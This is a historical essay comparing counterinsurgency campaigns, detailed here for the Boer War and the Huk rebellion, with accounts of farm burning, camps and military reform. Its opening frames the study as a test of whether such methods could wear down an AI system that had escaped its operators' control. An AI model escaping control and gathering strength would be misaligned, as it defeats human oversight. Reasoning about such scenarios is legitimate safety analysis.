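# How strong sides have defeated patient insurgents, and whether the same methods would work against a hostile AI

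## How a weaker side wins by waiting, and how it can be stopped

An insurgency is an organised armed attempt by a weaker group to overthrow a government or break away from it. Counterinsurgency is everything the government and its allies do to defeat that attempt, from patrols and arrests to land reform and elections. Insurgents rarely have the men or weapons to beat an army in open battle, so many follow a protracted strategy. They avoid decisive battles, try to survive, and count on the stronger side to lose strength or patience. This sometimes works, but it failed in South Africa, the Philippines, Malaya and Sri Lanka. Those four campaigns show how a stronger side can win such a war and what it loses in the process. A related question now is whether people could use comparable means to wear down an AI system that escaped its operators' control and slowly gathered strength.

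Definitions of insurgency differ on borderline cases. Ben Connable and Martin Libicki of RAND, an American research organisation, compared 89 wars in *How Insurgencies End* (2010), and their definition also included groups that fight to expel a foreign force or win greater rights. The wider definition matters for South Africa, where the fighters were citizens of two republics that Britain had just annexed. The British saw them as rebels, but they saw themselves as the army of an occupied country.

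### Why survival can be enough

A government has to guard every place guerrillas might strike. A dozen men who could blow up any bridge in a province force it to post guards at all of them. The war therefore costs the government far more than it costs the insurgents, and the gap widens every year. David Galula, a French officer whose 1964 book became a standard text on counterinsurgency, concluded that insurgents can accept a long war but governments should not. The American military writer Thomas Hammes wrote that an opponent who cannot finish the insurgents off must either keep fighting, perhaps indefinitely, or go home.

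Three underground Jewish organisations rose against British rule in Palestine in 1944. Britain deployed as many as 100,000 soldiers against them, along with police and special forces. The troops sealed off and searched districts, made mass arrests and imposed martial law in some areas. *Paths to Victory* (2013), a RAND study by Christopher Paul, Colin Clarke, Beth Grill and colleagues, judges that these tactics generally succeeded. Britain still gave up in late 1947, because it wanted Palestine less than its opponents did. The political scientist Andrew Mack later built a general theory from this kind of imbalance. The breakup of the European empires also helped the insurgents, so the RAND team left Palestine out of its statistical comparisons.

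Mao Tse-tung, who led the Chinese communists through two decades of such fighting, went further. He saw very little hope of destroying a guerrilla movement once it had survived its first phase and won the sympathy of 15 to 25 per cent of the population.

Wearing down a stronger side works only if that side can accept defeat. Britain could leave Palestine and survive as a state, but a government fighting on its own soil has nowhere to withdraw to. Abraham Guillén, a theorist of urban guerrilla war who sympathised with the insurgents, thought that victory goes to whichever side endures longest, which could be the stronger one. RAND's *How Insurgencies End* similarly concludes that insurgents do not win merely by holding out.

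### What an insurgency lives on

Fighters need food, weapons, money, somewhere to sleep, information about the army's movements, and replacements for the men they lose. These are tangible support, whether people provide them freely or at gunpoint. Popular support, by contrast, is the population's approval of one side. A shopkeeper who pays a gang gives it tangible support, even if he loathes it.

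Popular support and supplies often rise and fall together. In the Philippines after 1946, sympathetic villagers formed local groups to feed and inform the Huks, a peasant movement under communist leaders. But insurgents can also get supplies without local support, either from a foreign state or emigrants abroad, or by taking them from civilians by force. According to some reports, the Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in northern Sri Lanka, forced children into their ranks and seized money from civilians.

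In the 1960s many people who thought about these wars believed that popular support decided them. *Insurgency and Counterinsurgency* (Wolf, 1965) counted this belief among the "new myths" of its subtitle. *Rebellion and Authority* (Leites and Wolf, 1970) then offered an economist's account, in which people choose sides by weighing costs and benefits. Capable rebels know this, so they use force selectively and try to make the government look certain to lose. On this account, a government should respond with good intelligence and with force aimed precisely enough to make people comply, and should not expect much from speeches about hearts and minds. This justifies less brutality than it may seem to, because people who weigh costs and benefits will also consider how soldiers treat them. That is presumably why Leites and Wolf insist that the force be discriminating. Four decades later, RAND's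 *Paths to Victory* reached a compatible result: when supplies and popular approval favoured different sides, the side favoured by supplies usually won.

A sanctuary is a place where the weaker side can rest and rebuild because the stronger side cannot or will not enter. It may lie across a border, with or without the neighbouring state's consent, or in jungle or mountains inside the country. Mao held that guerrillas can fight for a time without a rear area but cannot last without bases. Che Guevara distrusted fixed bases and wanted his fighters to keep moving. His advice suited the mountains of Cuba, but RAND judged that it did not suit other places.

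Population control means restricting where civilians live and move so that they cannot supply insurgents. Its methods include curfews, identity cards, food rationing and resettlement, in which a government moves civilians, usually by force, into guarded settlements. These measures will probably work better than chasing the insurgents, but they punish many civilians who did nothing wrong.

A government also needs political will, the readiness to bear the burdens of a campaign until it ends. Even a government that can afford a long campaign may abandon it after years without visible progress. Political will also involves more than continued spending. RAND's *Paths to Victory* examined whether officials and soldiers were trying to win at all, or were enriching themselves, avoiding combat, or prolonging the conflict to keep foreign aid coming.

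### Recruits and losses

A simple sum connects these terms:

fighters next year = fighters now + recruits − losses

Losses here include everyone who leaves the force, whether they are killed, are captured, surrender or desert. A hypothetical insurgency of 8,000 fighters might lose 2,000 a year and recruit 2,000. Its enemy could truthfully announce every year that it had eliminated 2,000 insurgents, but after twenty years and 40,000 losses, the insurgency would still have 8,000 fighters.

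| Invented case, starting from 8,000 fighters | Recruits a year | Losses a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 2,000 | 2,000 | Never shrinks |
| Recruits fall, losses stay the same | 500 | 2,000 | Gone in a little over five years |
| Losses double, recruits stay the same | 2,000 | 4,000 | Gone in four years |
| Losses and recruits both double | 4,000 | 4,000 | Never shrinks |

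The stronger side can raise the insurgents' losses or cut their recruitment. Supplies affect both. Hungry men desert, and men without ammunition have to expose themselves by raiding for it. Sanctuary keeps losses down because fighters who can rest out of reach don't have to fight when the army wants them to. *Paths to Victory* sorts the government's tools by target (the fighters or the people who supply them) and by method (physical force or the removal of grievances), and every combination affects losses or recruitment. An amnesty, for instance, removes fighters without a shot, and a fair election may persuade a villager that he has no reason to feed the insurgents.

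RAND observed in *How Insurgencies End* that casualties heavy enough to break a regular army often fail to exhaust an insurgency's supply of recruits. The last row of the table suggests one reason. If soldiers wreck a village to kill ten fighters, and ten of the villagers' sons join up in anger, the insurgency is as large as before. An army can even drive up recruitment without inflicting many losses. In the first years of the Huk rebellion, the Philippine Constabulary raided villages, stole from the people in them and, by RAND's account, treated them worse than the Huks did, while its encirclements and sweeps caught few Huks.

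Harsh methods, whether or not they are defensible, do not always bring an insurgency more recruits. A man must both want to join and have a way to do it. Burning his farm may well make him want to join, but forcing him to live behind a guarded fence takes away his means of doing so. Whether the insurgency grows or shrinks depends on which effect is larger. Calculation alone cannot settle that in advance, because it depends on how many troops the government has, how well it can seal the area, and how long it can keep the fence guarded.

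The invented case also assumes that the army can keep removing 2,000 fighters a year as the insurgent force shrinks. The survivors probably become harder to find. Suppose the army removes a quarter of whoever is left each year, while 500 recruits still arrive. The force falls to 6,500 after one year and to about 3,400 after five, then levels off near 2,000. Real insurgencies seem to behave more like this. Gordon McCormick and two co-authors, on whose work RAND drew, found that losing insurgencies decline more slowly over time, while losing governments collapse faster. The end of a successful campaign is therefore slow and expensive, and it comes when the danger looks small and voters can think of better uses for the money.

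The remaining option is to outlast the enemy. This requires no improvement in either number, only that the stronger side keep fighting for longer than the insurgents can. The numbers can look excellent even when this strategy is failing. In South Vietnam, an American-backed programme encouraged communist fighters to change sides. In the year after the Tet Offensive of 1968, a wave of communist attacks across the country, the programme reported more than 40,000 defectors, up from about 18,000. Some had come for money or for a rest from the fighting, but the figure looked like progress, and many observers at the time believed that the communists had suffered a serious defeat. In those same months, American support for the war was crumbling and troop numbers were starting to fall. The communist North overthrew the South's government in 1975.

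### What counts as defeat

Here, defeat means that the insurgents stop fighting without reaching their main aim, even if they win concessions. RAND's *How Insurgencies End* uses a stricter standard, classifying a war as "mixed" if the government survived but gave some ground. That standard does not suit this report because concessions were sometimes part of how the stronger side won. A drawback of the looser definition is that it includes some victories that did serious political damage and took many lives.

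Malaya is hard to classify. The communist insurgents there fought to drive the British out and rule the country themselves. The British did leave, but they handed power to Malay and Chinese politicians who opposed the insurgents, and the insurgents never ruled. By the test above they were defeated, though a reader who takes the end of British rule as their main aim could fairly disagree.

It can also be hard to say when the fighting stopped. The Huk leader Luis Taruc surrendered in 1954, but bands of his followers fought on until 1956. There was very little combat in Malaya after 1954, yet the state of emergency lasted until 31 July 1960. A defeated movement can return. Peru beat the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency, in 1992 but had to face it again ten years later because, in RAND's view, it had done too little about the rural grievances behind the insurgency.

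All four campaigns pass the test. Two were the final phases of longer wars. The South African war began in 1899 with conventional battles, and the Tamil Tigers had been fighting since about 1983.

| Campaign | Stronger side | Insurgents | Peak number of insurgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1900–1902 | British Empire | Boer forces of the Transvaal and the Orange Free State | Tens of thousands; no firm count |
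| Philippines, 1946–1954 | Philippine government, with American aid | Huks | At least 5,000 active fighters and 10,000 lightly armed reserves |
| Malaya, 1948–1960 | Britain and the Malayan government | Malayan Races' Liberation Army, led by communists | Just under 8,000 |
| Sri Lanka, 2006–2009 | Sri Lankan government | Tamil Tigers | Thousands; estimates differ widely |

The figures in the last column are the least reliable, because it is hard to establish the peak size of a force whose members hide, go home for the harvest and come back. RAND's *Paths to Victory* gives the Philippine and Malayan figures. The Philippine figure covers the first years of the rebellion, so the true peak may have been higher. The Malayan figure is for 1950–51. It happens to match the invented force of 8,000, but the recruits and losses in the invented case are not Malayan figures.

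## South Africa, 1900–1902: blockhouses, farm burning and camps

The South African War, or Boer War, began in October 1899 between Britain and two small Boer republics, the Transvaal and the Orange Free State. The Boers, mostly descendants of Dutch settlers, had almost no professional soldiers. Citizens, called burghers, fought as mounted riflemen in units called commandos. They won the early battles, but in February 1900 a new British commander, Lord Roberts, trapped more than 4,000 of them at Paardeberg. He entered Bloemfontein, the Free State capital, on 13 March and Pretoria, the Transvaal capital, on 5 June. Nobody defended either city, and Roberts thought the war was nearly over.

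### Why the capitals did not matter

The Boers had already changed their plan. On 17 March their presidents and generals met at Kroonstad and agreed to fight in smaller, faster units without wagon trains, and to attack the railways and the British rear. *Boer Guerrilla and British Counter-Guerrilla Operations in South Africa, 1899 to 1902* (Wessels, 2011) explains that they hoped a long war would drain Britain's resources and turn its voters against the fighting, so that London would offer better terms. This strategy did not require a capital. Alfred Milner, the British High Commissioner, wrote that a more highly organised state would have collapsed without its treasury and archives, but that the Boers could do without them for a long time.

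Roberts tried to end the war gently by inviting burghers to hand in their weapons, swear neutrality and go home. About 20,000 did so, roughly a third of them. But his troops held little beyond the towns and railways, so they could not protect men who had sworn neutrality. Boer commanders went round the farms and called many of these men back to arms.

The commandos needed no supply depots. People on the farms gave them food, fodder and news of British movements, and cared for their wounded. The commandos took much of the rest from the British. On 7 June 1900 Christiaan de Wet, the best-known of the guerrilla generals, captured weapons and stores worth more than £100,000 at Roodewal station. Deneys Reitz, a young burgher, recalled trailing British columns to pick up the cartridges that careless soldiers had dropped. A Boer delegation toured Europe and the United States in 1900 and found plenty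 of sympathy, but foreign governments gave very little material help.

### Burning the farms

Roberts began with reprisals, announcing on 16 June 1900 that his troops would burn the nearest homestead after every attack on a railway. In September he extended the threat to every homestead within 16 kilometres of an attack, along with the crops and livestock. The historian Fransjohan Pretorius describes these steps in the University of Pretoria's *Concentration camps in the South African War*.

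The reprisals did not protect the railways. *The British defence of the Pretoria–Delagoa Bay railway* (Aitken, 1999) follows one line that ran east from Pretoria towards the sea. British troops raided and burned farms near it in November 1900, and attacks on the line then became more frequent and more destructive. The reprisals lacked the discrimination that Leites and Wolf recommend, because a farmer who obeyed the British could still lose his home when a commando he could not stop blew up the track nearby.

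Lord Kitchener, who succeeded Roberts at the end of November 1900, stopped trying to change people's loyalty and tried instead to cut off the commandos' tangible support. On 21 December he told his officers that he wanted to remove every man, woman and child, Black and white, from districts where commandos kept returning. He reasoned that disloyal people on the farms would supply the commandos willingly, and that loyal ones would not dare refuse.

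By Wessels's count, the British army destroyed about 30,000 Boer farmhouses, and more than 100,000 dwellings when the homes of Black farm workers are included. It also wrecked more than 40 towns and villages in whole or in part. In *More Homes Destroyed*, the British welfare campaigner Emily Hobhouse quotes a Reuters telegram of January 1901 reporting that the country around Kimberley was being emptied, with women and children arriving by wagon and train. One officer, whose regiment was ordered to slaughter 30,000 sheep, called it the most disgusting thing he had ever had to do.

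### Blockhouses, wire and drives

Kitchener took command of about 210,000 white soldiers, against at most 35,000 Boers in the field. This advantage was limited because nearly half of his men were guarding towns and railways, and the Boers could move through two countries and much of the Cape Colony. He responded by reducing the area in which they could move. Scholtz, who compared five counterinsurgency wars in southern Africa, found that a government's chances improve as it confines insurgents to a smaller area.

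A blockhouse was a small fort for a handful of riflemen. The army began building them along the railways in January 1901 to replace open trenches, which took too many men to hold. The early designs were slow and expensive to build. Major Rice of the Royal Engineers thought of a round blockhouse while watching a machine roll corrugated iron into water tanks. His design was made of two iron cylinders, one inside the other, with shingle packed between them. It needed little skilled labour or transport, and the army could put up thousands.

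Wire fences ran between the blockhouses. According to *Blockhouses*, on a website about the war, the fences zigzagged so that neighbouring garrisons could fire along them without hitting each other. Soldiers hung tins on the wire that rattled when anyone touched it. Blockhouses on the Delagoa Bay railway were about a mile and a half apart at first and eventually as little as 400 yards apart. Elsewhere they were usually between half a mile and a mile apart. The finished system had about 8,000 blockhouses along some 3,700 miles of lines, though Simon Green, whose book is reviewed in The Past's *Anglo-Boer War Blockhouses*, puts the number of blockhouses nearer 9,000. About 60,000 men guarded the lines, seven or eight to a blockhouse, and 25,000 of them were Black or Coloured, the South African term for people of mixed ancestry.

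The system worked as a defence for trains. On 27 June 1901 General Ben Viljoen tried to take about 600 men and their wagons across the Delagoa Bay line between two blockhouses 1,000 yards apart. His men attacked both blockhouses, but an armoured train arrived with a searchlight and guns, and the Boers scattered with heavy losses. By early July attacks on that railway had almost stopped. Captain Hindon, the most successful train wrecker, moved to the northern Transvaal and blew up a train there in August.

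That same month the British began to use the railway as a barrier. Mounted columns drove commandos across country and tried to pin them against the wire. Kitchener nearly doubled the number of columns, from 38 to more than 70, and put infantrymen on horseback to fill them. Of the almost 670,000 horses, mules and donkeys that the British used in the war, about 400,000 died.

The early hunts caught very little. In February 1901 some 14,000 men chased De Wet, who covered 1,300 kilometres in 43 days and escaped. That October a British officer surprised a Boer camp in the Cape Colony at dawn, killing one man and taking 14 prisoners, which Kitchener thought worth reporting in a despatch (The London Gazette, 1902). In his next despatch he stressed territory instead, writing that the enclosed areas had grown considerably and the enemy's field of operations had shrunk accordingly.

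Between February and May 1902 he launched five larger drives in the north-east of the Free State, with mounted men advancing in long lines instead of separate columns. The leaders still got away. According to Wessels, the Boers lost many men and horses in the drives and others were persuaded to surrender, although a whole commando was seldom destroyed. Davitt, an Irish supporter of the Boers, was therefore too dismissive when he called one of these efforts a "waterhaul", a net that comes up without fish, in *Diary of the War*. Wessels also finds that when the British pushed a commando against a blockhouse line, most of its riders usually got across. Wagons and cattle were presumably harder to get through.

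The total number of Boers still fighting is a better measure of British progress than the number captured in any one operation. It fell from about 35,000 when Kitchener took command to about 21,000 in April 1902, a net loss of about 800 a month. About 4,000 of the 21,000 were rebels from the Cape Colony, so only about 17,000 came from the two republics.

Some of the missing men had changed sides. About 5,500 former burghers, whom other Boers called "joiners", served with the British in units such as the National Scouts. By the end of the war there was roughly one joiner for every three republican burghers still in the field. The joiners knew the country and their old comrades' habits, so each was more useful to the British than another soldier from Britain. Several thousand Black men also rode with the British columns, many as scouts.

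The Boers' coming defeat was not obvious from the battles. On 7 March 1902, twelve weeks before the peace, the Boer general Koos de la Rey routed a British column at Tweebosch and captured its commander, Lord Methuen, along with hundreds of his men.

### The camps

The farm burning left families with nowhere to live, and for some months the army abandoned them on the open veld. From the middle of 1900 it also opened camps, at first largely for burghers who had sworn neutrality and now feared their own side. British officials went on defending the whole system as protection for these men. As late as January 1902 The Spectator was blaming the camps on the Boer general Louis Botha, who had threatened men who surrendered. But by then the families of men who were still fighting or already prisoners outnumbered the families under protection by seven to three, and they received smaller rations.

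Most people in the camps had not chosen to come. The University of Cape Town's *British Concentration Camps* database includes an account of one group that soldiers brought in on open wagons, without letting them prepare food for the journey. The children drank from foul pools along the way, and nearly all of the twenty fell ill with dysentery. Piet Fourie's only child, a two-year-old, died.

The army put Black civilians in separate camps, usually counted as 66, which held about 116,000 people by May 1902. It wanted these civilians off the land so that the commandos could not get food from them, and it wanted the men to work in the gold mines.

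Hobhouse sailed for South Africa in December 1900 and toured several of the white camps. She found ten or twelve people in a single tent, families sleeping on damp ground, maggoty meat and too little fuel to cook it. She called the system "a wholesale cruelty", though she thought the local officials were doing their best with very little. She came home in May 1901 to campaign. The government then sent out a committee of six women under Millicent Fawcett, a leader of the women's suffrage movement, and left Hobhouse off it. The committee spent three months inspecting water, food, shelter and medical care, and many of its recommendations matched hers. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Second Boer War concentration camps*, Fawcett blamed much of the disaster on a failure to follow elementary rules of hygiene.

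Measles, typhoid, dysentery and pneumonia spread through the crowded tents. In October 1901, five months after Hobhouse's return, 3,156 of the roughly 113,500 people in the white camps died, an annual rate of about 334 per thousand. Milner's civilian officials did not take over from the army until November, and by February 1902 the annual rate had fallen to 69 per thousand. That was still more than three times Glasgow's rate of 21, although *The Boer War and Malayan Emergency* (Doherty, 2018) repeats an old claim that it was lower. The Black camps improved more slowly. According to South African History Online, 972 of about 101,000 people there died in March 1902, which is an annual rate of 115 per thousand.

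Historians still disagree about the totals:

| Source of the estimate | Deaths in white camps | Deaths in Black camps |
|---|---|---|
| Official counts | 27,927 | At least 14,154 |
| Pretorius | About 28,000 | About 20,000 |
| Wessels | At least 31,000 | At least 23,000, possibly more than 31,000 |

The number of Black dead is less certain, because the British kept incomplete records of them. G. Benneyworth examined the graveyards and concluded that at least 20,000 had died. Stowell Kessler, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the Black camps, thought the number could be as high as 25,000, according to UCT News' *From Korea via Mississippi to a PhD on black concentration camps* (2003). Even the official counts for all the camps add up to about 42,000 deaths, more than the number of Boers in the field when Kitchener took command.

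### Did the camps shorten the war?

Doherty thinks the camps did what Kitchener wanted. They cut the commandos off from the population, and by the end the Boers had to make dangerous raids on British units just to get basic necessities. He compares the camps with the resettlement of civilians in Malaya fifty years later, which had the same purpose and killed far fewer people.

*Using Barbaric Methods in South Africa* (Jewell, 2003) calls the camps the worst British blunder of the war. It argues that the Boers got most of their arms, and some of their food and clothing, from the British anyway. The burnings gave them a reason to keep fighting, and the camps freed them from having to feed and protect their families. Jan Smuts, who led a commando deep into the Cape Colony in 1901, was sickened by the slaughtered herds he passed and fought on until the peace.

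Both authors rely on the fact that the commandos lived partly off the British army, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. De Wet was already emptying British depots in June 1900, before the clearances began, so taking British supplies does not prove that his men were starving. But captured food was irregular, as Jewell himself says, and men who had once been able to eat at any farm must have felt the loss.

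Kitchener's own conduct gives some support to Jewell. In December 1901, weeks before his largest drives, he ordered his columns to stop bringing in the families of men who were still fighting. The timing suggests that he did not consider the camps his best weapon. Leaving families with the commandos also slowed the fighters and gave them more people to feed. But the order is weak evidence, because Kitchener had other reasons to stop. By then the deaths had become a scandal in Britain, the camps were full, and the army had already stripped much of the country.

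Destroying crops and herds deprived the commandos of food whether or not the army then interned the families. Internment also removed people who could replant, pass on news or hide a wounded man, but the army then had to feed them. From the evidence, I think destroying the farms shortened the war, but nobody has shown that the camps did so by cutting off supplies.

The deaths in the camps may have mattered more than the loss of supplies. When the Boer leaders met to discuss peace, the suffering of the interned civilians was among their reasons for giving up. If the camps helped to end the war, it was probably because so many people died in them, which neither Kitchener nor anyone else had planned.

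Anger brought the commandos some recruits from burnt farms, but too few to replace their losses. The Boers were a small people, and no more than 78,000 men fought on their side in the whole war. Their best hope of new fighters was their fellow Afrikaners in the Cape Colony, about 11,000 of whom had rebelled in 1899. When the commandos returned to the colony in December 1900, no more than 5,000 joined them.

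In *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* (2007), the political scientist Alexander Downes points out that some governments have defeated insurgents with indiscriminate violence against civilians, despite the common belief that such violence drives civilians to the insurgents. He looks for the conditions that allow it to succeed. His only case study is this war, so the article is not independent support for a lesson drawn from South Africa, and a single case cannot show how often brutality succeeds. The Boers were also unusually vulnerable to it, since they had few men to replace their losses and no foreign state to supply them.

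### Protest in Britain

The Boer plan depended on British voters, and for a time in 1901 it seemed that it might work. On 14 June the Liberal leader, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, condemned the "methods of barbarism" in South Africa. Lesniewski (2024) notes that this famous phrase does not convey the whole speech, which began with heavy irony. Campbell-Bannerman said that now Britain had beaten these people, its policy was apparently to punish them as cruelly as possible, burn their homes and smash their farm tools. Milner admitted privately that the deaths in the camps had upset many people who could not be called pro-Boer.

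The government made concessions on the camps while continuing to supply Kitchener with men for the war. It sent the Fawcett committee, moved the camps to civilian control and did more to keep the inmates alive. A contemporary history on Project Gutenberg records that in February 1901 the War Office decided to send Kitchener another 30,000 mounted troops. Ministers also felt able to ignore awkward questions. In March 1902 an MP asked what food and shelter the army had provided in 1900 for the women and children it had made homeless. The war secretary, St John Brodrick, replied that he had nothing to add to an earlier answer (Hansard, 1902).

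Opponents of the war had done badly in the general election of 1900, so the government had little to fear in Parliament. In its previous war with the Transvaal, in 1880–81, Britain lost every battle and conceded self-rule after about three months. It had more at stake this time because prospectors had found gold in the Transvaal in 1886. Kitchener could also report steady progress, which Wessels thinks helped keep the public behind the war.

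Wessels believes the outcome was never really in doubt, which seems right as a judgement about armies and navies. But the Boers were counting on Britain to tire of the war, as it had in 1881. Britain kept fighting, and winning took more than £200 million and almost 450,000 white soldiers.

### The peace of Vereeniging

Boer delegates met at Vereeniging, south of Johannesburg, on 15 May 1902. Many of their men still in the field had no horse, rifle or ammunition. The British vastly outnumbered them, and more and more Black and Coloured men were fighting on the British side, which made the Boers fear revenge for past wrongs. The delegates also had to consider the people in the camps. On 31 May they voted by 54 to 6 to accept the British terms, and both sides signed the treaty in Pretoria late that night.

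The Boers lost their independence and became subjects of King Edward VII. In return, the prisoners of war could come home, and most fighters were safe from prosecution. Burghers kept their property, courts and schools could use Dutch, and Britain promised eventual self-government. Britain also gave £3 million towards rebuilding, about 1.5 per cent of what it had spent on the war, and offered cheap loans.

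Another of the terms harmed Black South Africans. In Article 8, Britain agreed not to decide whether Black people in the former republics could vote until after those territories had self-government. This left the decision to white voters, who were certain to refuse. Black and Coloured people had no delegate at Vereeniging, though as many as 140,000 of them had served with the British army and at least 14,000 Black civilians had died in its camps.

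Britain granted self-government to the Transvaal in 1906 and to the Free State in 1907, with only white men voting. Botha became the first prime minister of a united South Africa in 1910, eight years after his surrender. The research project *Securing Europe, Fighting its enemies* links the bitterness of the war to the National Party's victory in 1948 and so to apartheid, though other causes surely contributed over those 46 years. The effect of Article 8 is much easier to trace, because Britain had put it in writing.

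## The Philippines, 1946–1954: arrests, army reform and clean elections

From 1946 to 1950, Philippine government troops robbed and terrorised the villages that fed the Huk rebels, though the government never stripped the countryside as extensively as Britain had done to defeat the Boers. The revolt grew during those years, but over the next four a better-run army reduced the Huks to scattered bands. Writers on the war disagree about how much of this success came from reform and how much from arrests, military pressure and the Huks' lack of outside help.

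The Hukbalahap, or Huks, began in March 1942 as guerrillas fighting the Japanese occupation. Luis Taruc founded the movement with help from Communist Party leaders, and he commanded it. The Huks were based in central Luzon, the rice-growing plain north of Manila.

### Why the tenants rebelled

Most farmers on the plain worked land they did not own. The political scientist Benedict Kerkvliet found in the 1939 census that tenants ran 66 per cent of the farms in Nueva Ecija, one of the plain's provinces. *The Hukbalahap Insurrection* (Greenberg 1986), a study for the US Army, reports that by 1941 four out of five farmers on Luzon were hopelessly in debt to their landlords.

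Many landlords fled during the war, and the Huks ran the local government in several provinces. The landlords returned to claim their land as American troops were disarming the Huks and jailing Taruc. The authorities promised back pay and places in the military police to guerrillas who had served under American command, but made the same offer to only two Huk squadrons.

The movement still took part in the elections of 1946. Its political wing, an alliance of communists, peasant unions and labour unions, won six seats in Congress, including one for Taruc. The new president, Manuel Roxas, had promised to wipe out the Huks within sixty days of taking office. He used his influence in Congress to keep the six winners from taking their seats, and Taruc went back to the hills.

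Kerkvliet's *The Huk Rebellion* (1977) treats such episodes as part of a longer conflict. According to its Philippine publisher, Ateneo de Manila University Press, he traces the revolt to worsening conditions on the land in the 1920s, then to the hostility of landlords and officials as peasants organised and won more votes. The Japanese occupation also played a part.

Individual tenants' reasons for taking up arms are harder to establish. Greenberg cites a study of 400 captured Huks in which 95 per cent said they had joined for land reform, though prisoners may have given the answer they thought would help them. In Kerkvliet's book, Taruc also lists land reform among the reasons, but adds that people often joined because "they simply had to defend themselves". The difference matters in explaining how the revolt ended, because a government can call off its troops much faster than it can redistribute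 land.

### Huk hunts

Roxas backed the constabulary's raids on the villages. The Civil Guards, armed bands that worked for landlords and provincial governors, joined in these "Huk hunts", and both forces tortured people for information. Greenberg judges that nothing won the Huks more recruits than the conduct of these two forces. In 1947 about 2,000 troops marched on the Huk stronghold around Mount Arayat, accompanied by reporters, food vendors and sightseers. The Huks knew the troops were coming, and most escaped.

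The army's behaviour did not improve. On Good Friday 1950 soldiers avenged the death of one officer by killing 100 men, women and children at Bacolor, in Pampanga province, and burning 130 homes. In Laguna, troops lined up fifty farmers who had been at a village dance and shot them as suspected Huks. Soldiers at checkpoints demanded money from travellers, as the chief of staff discovered when he drove up to one in civilian clothes.

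The tenants could not improve their situation through elections either. In 1949 both main parties sent thugs to the polls, and in more than one province there were more ballots than inhabitants. The Huks changed their slogan from "Land for the Landless" to "Bullets, not Ballots".

Two operations showed that government forces could fight the Huks effectively through persistence or deception, but both were exceptions. In April 1949 a Huk commander ambushed and killed Aurora Quezon, the widow of a popular former president, and her daughter. President Elpidio Quirino, who had succeeded Roxas the year before, ordered 4,000 troops to stay in the mountains until they had caught the killers. In just under four months they killed 146 Huks, including the commander, and destroyed a whole regional command. In 1948 the 47 men of a constabulary unit called Force X had learned Huk customs from prisoners,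 dressed as guerrillas and lived in a Huk camp for several days before attacking it and killing 82 people. Three weeks later two Huk squadrons met by chance, and each took the other for Force X and opened fire.

By 1950, according to Greenberg, the Huks had about 15,000 fighters, 13,000 weapons and 100,000 active supporters. Tadem (2018) puts the number of armed men and women at 21,800, perhaps because the two sources count villagers who fought part-time differently. The Huks were strongest in the provinces of Nueva Ecija, Pampanga, Tarlac and Bulacan, where most officials left their offices before nightfall and slept in Manila. They were also raiding the city's outskirts. On 26 August 1950, at least 500 of them attacked an army camp in Tarlac and the town of Santa Cruz in Laguna, on opposite sides of Manila.

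By then their leaders had split over whether to keep waiting. In January 1950 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, declared that a revolutionary situation existed and brought forward its plan to seize power. Taruc thought this was premature and broke with the party leaders. He wanted to continue guerrilla raids and build support in the countryside, the patient strategy that had worked so far.

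### Arrests in Manila

Ramon Magsaysay became defence secretary in September 1950. He was a schoolteacher's son from Zambales, on the edge of Huk country, and had led guerrillas against the Japanese before entering Congress. He accepted the post on condition that Quirino gave him a free hand.

On 18 October troops simultaneously raided 22 places in Manila and captured the Politburo. A Huk named Tarciano Rizal had come to the city to kill Magsaysay, but decided to talk to him instead and showed him a woman delivering baskets of food to Politburo members. Greenberg tells this story as an example of Magsaysay's charm, but also records that army intelligence was already watching the group, so the raids might well have happened without Rizal.

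The raids gave the army information about Huk positions near Mount Arayat, and it attacked them in January 1951. They also led Quirino to suspend habeas corpus, the right of a prisoner to have a court review his detention. Before then, the authorities had to release a captured Huk within a day unless they could show evidence against him, and he might rejoin his unit the next day. The suspension kept captured fighters out of the war, but it also removed a protection from anyone the army wrongly suspected.

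Taruc and most of the field commanders were still free, and they answered with more raids. On 25 November a hundred Huks massacred nearly everyone in the village of Aglao, which had no garrison and had done nothing to provoke them. Taruc had the unit's commander tried and imprisoned, but the massacre outraged people across central Luzon, and the Huks, like the government, were now driving villagers away.

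### A better-behaved army

Magsaysay dismissed the chief of staff and the head of the constabulary soon after taking office. He visited outposts unannounced, often at night, and removed officers he found stealing or neglecting their duties. When one captain reported a 150,000-peso bribe to ignore a Huk ammunition store, Magsaysay promoted him during a state dinner.

Magsaysay used American money to raise soldiers' pay from 30 centavos a day to one peso, enough for them to buy food from villagers instead of taking it. Anyone with a complaint about the troops could send him a free telegram. About 59,000 arrived in the first year, and his staff answered each within three days. Army lawyers represented tenants for free in court cases against their landlords.

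Magsaysay favored small patrols that stayed out for days over the large sweeps that had caught so few people. He moved battalions between districts to break up corrupt local arrangements, but left their intelligence teams behind with card files on known and suspected Huks. The number of battalions rose from 10 to 26, and all but three served on Luzon. Patrols also attacked the Huks' food supply. Aircraft looked for the small farms the guerrillas had planted in the hills, and troops often waited until just before the harvest to destroy them.

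The army offered rewards for Huk leaders, including $50,000 for Taruc. Magsaysay set the rewards for some of Taruc's lieutenants even higher, to make the leaders jealous of each other. The army also bought weapons for cash. Greenberg repeats an estimate that these purchases removed as much as half of the Huks' weapons over five years, a serious loss because the Huks had trouble replacing them. The British were trying similar inducements in Malaya.

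Some abuses continued. Magsaysay gave patrol leaders cameras to prove their claims of enemy dead, and when a camera broke they sometimes brought back heads or strings of ears. In Taruc's home town of San Luis, soldiers staged an execution. They marched the villagers to a riverbank at gunpoint and made them watch troops on the far side pretend to bayonet and shoot twelve hooded prisoners. The prisoners were soldiers covered in animal blood, who shouted the names of local Huk supporters as they pretended to die. The terrified villagers then told interrogators what they knew. Frightening a village this way was still very different from shooting fifty farmers.

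### The election of 1951

The mid-term elections of November 1951 tested whether voters could remove the government's allies from office. Magsaysay mobilised army reservists and student cadets to guard the polling stations and escort the ballot boxes, and American officers watched some of the polls. About four million people voted, and the opposition won control of the Senate. Twenty-one people died in election violence, compared with several hundred in 1949.

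The result hurt Quirino's party but helped the state against the Huks. Greenberg reports that more Huks began to surrender that December and that the number of active squadrons fell. The army had also grown by nearly 60 per cent during 1951, so the election alone does not explain these changes. But it did make the slogan "Bullets, not Ballots" much less persuasive. In 1953 Magsaysay resigned, ran for president as the opposition candidate, and beat Quirino by 2.9 million votes to 1.3 million.

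### Land for a few families

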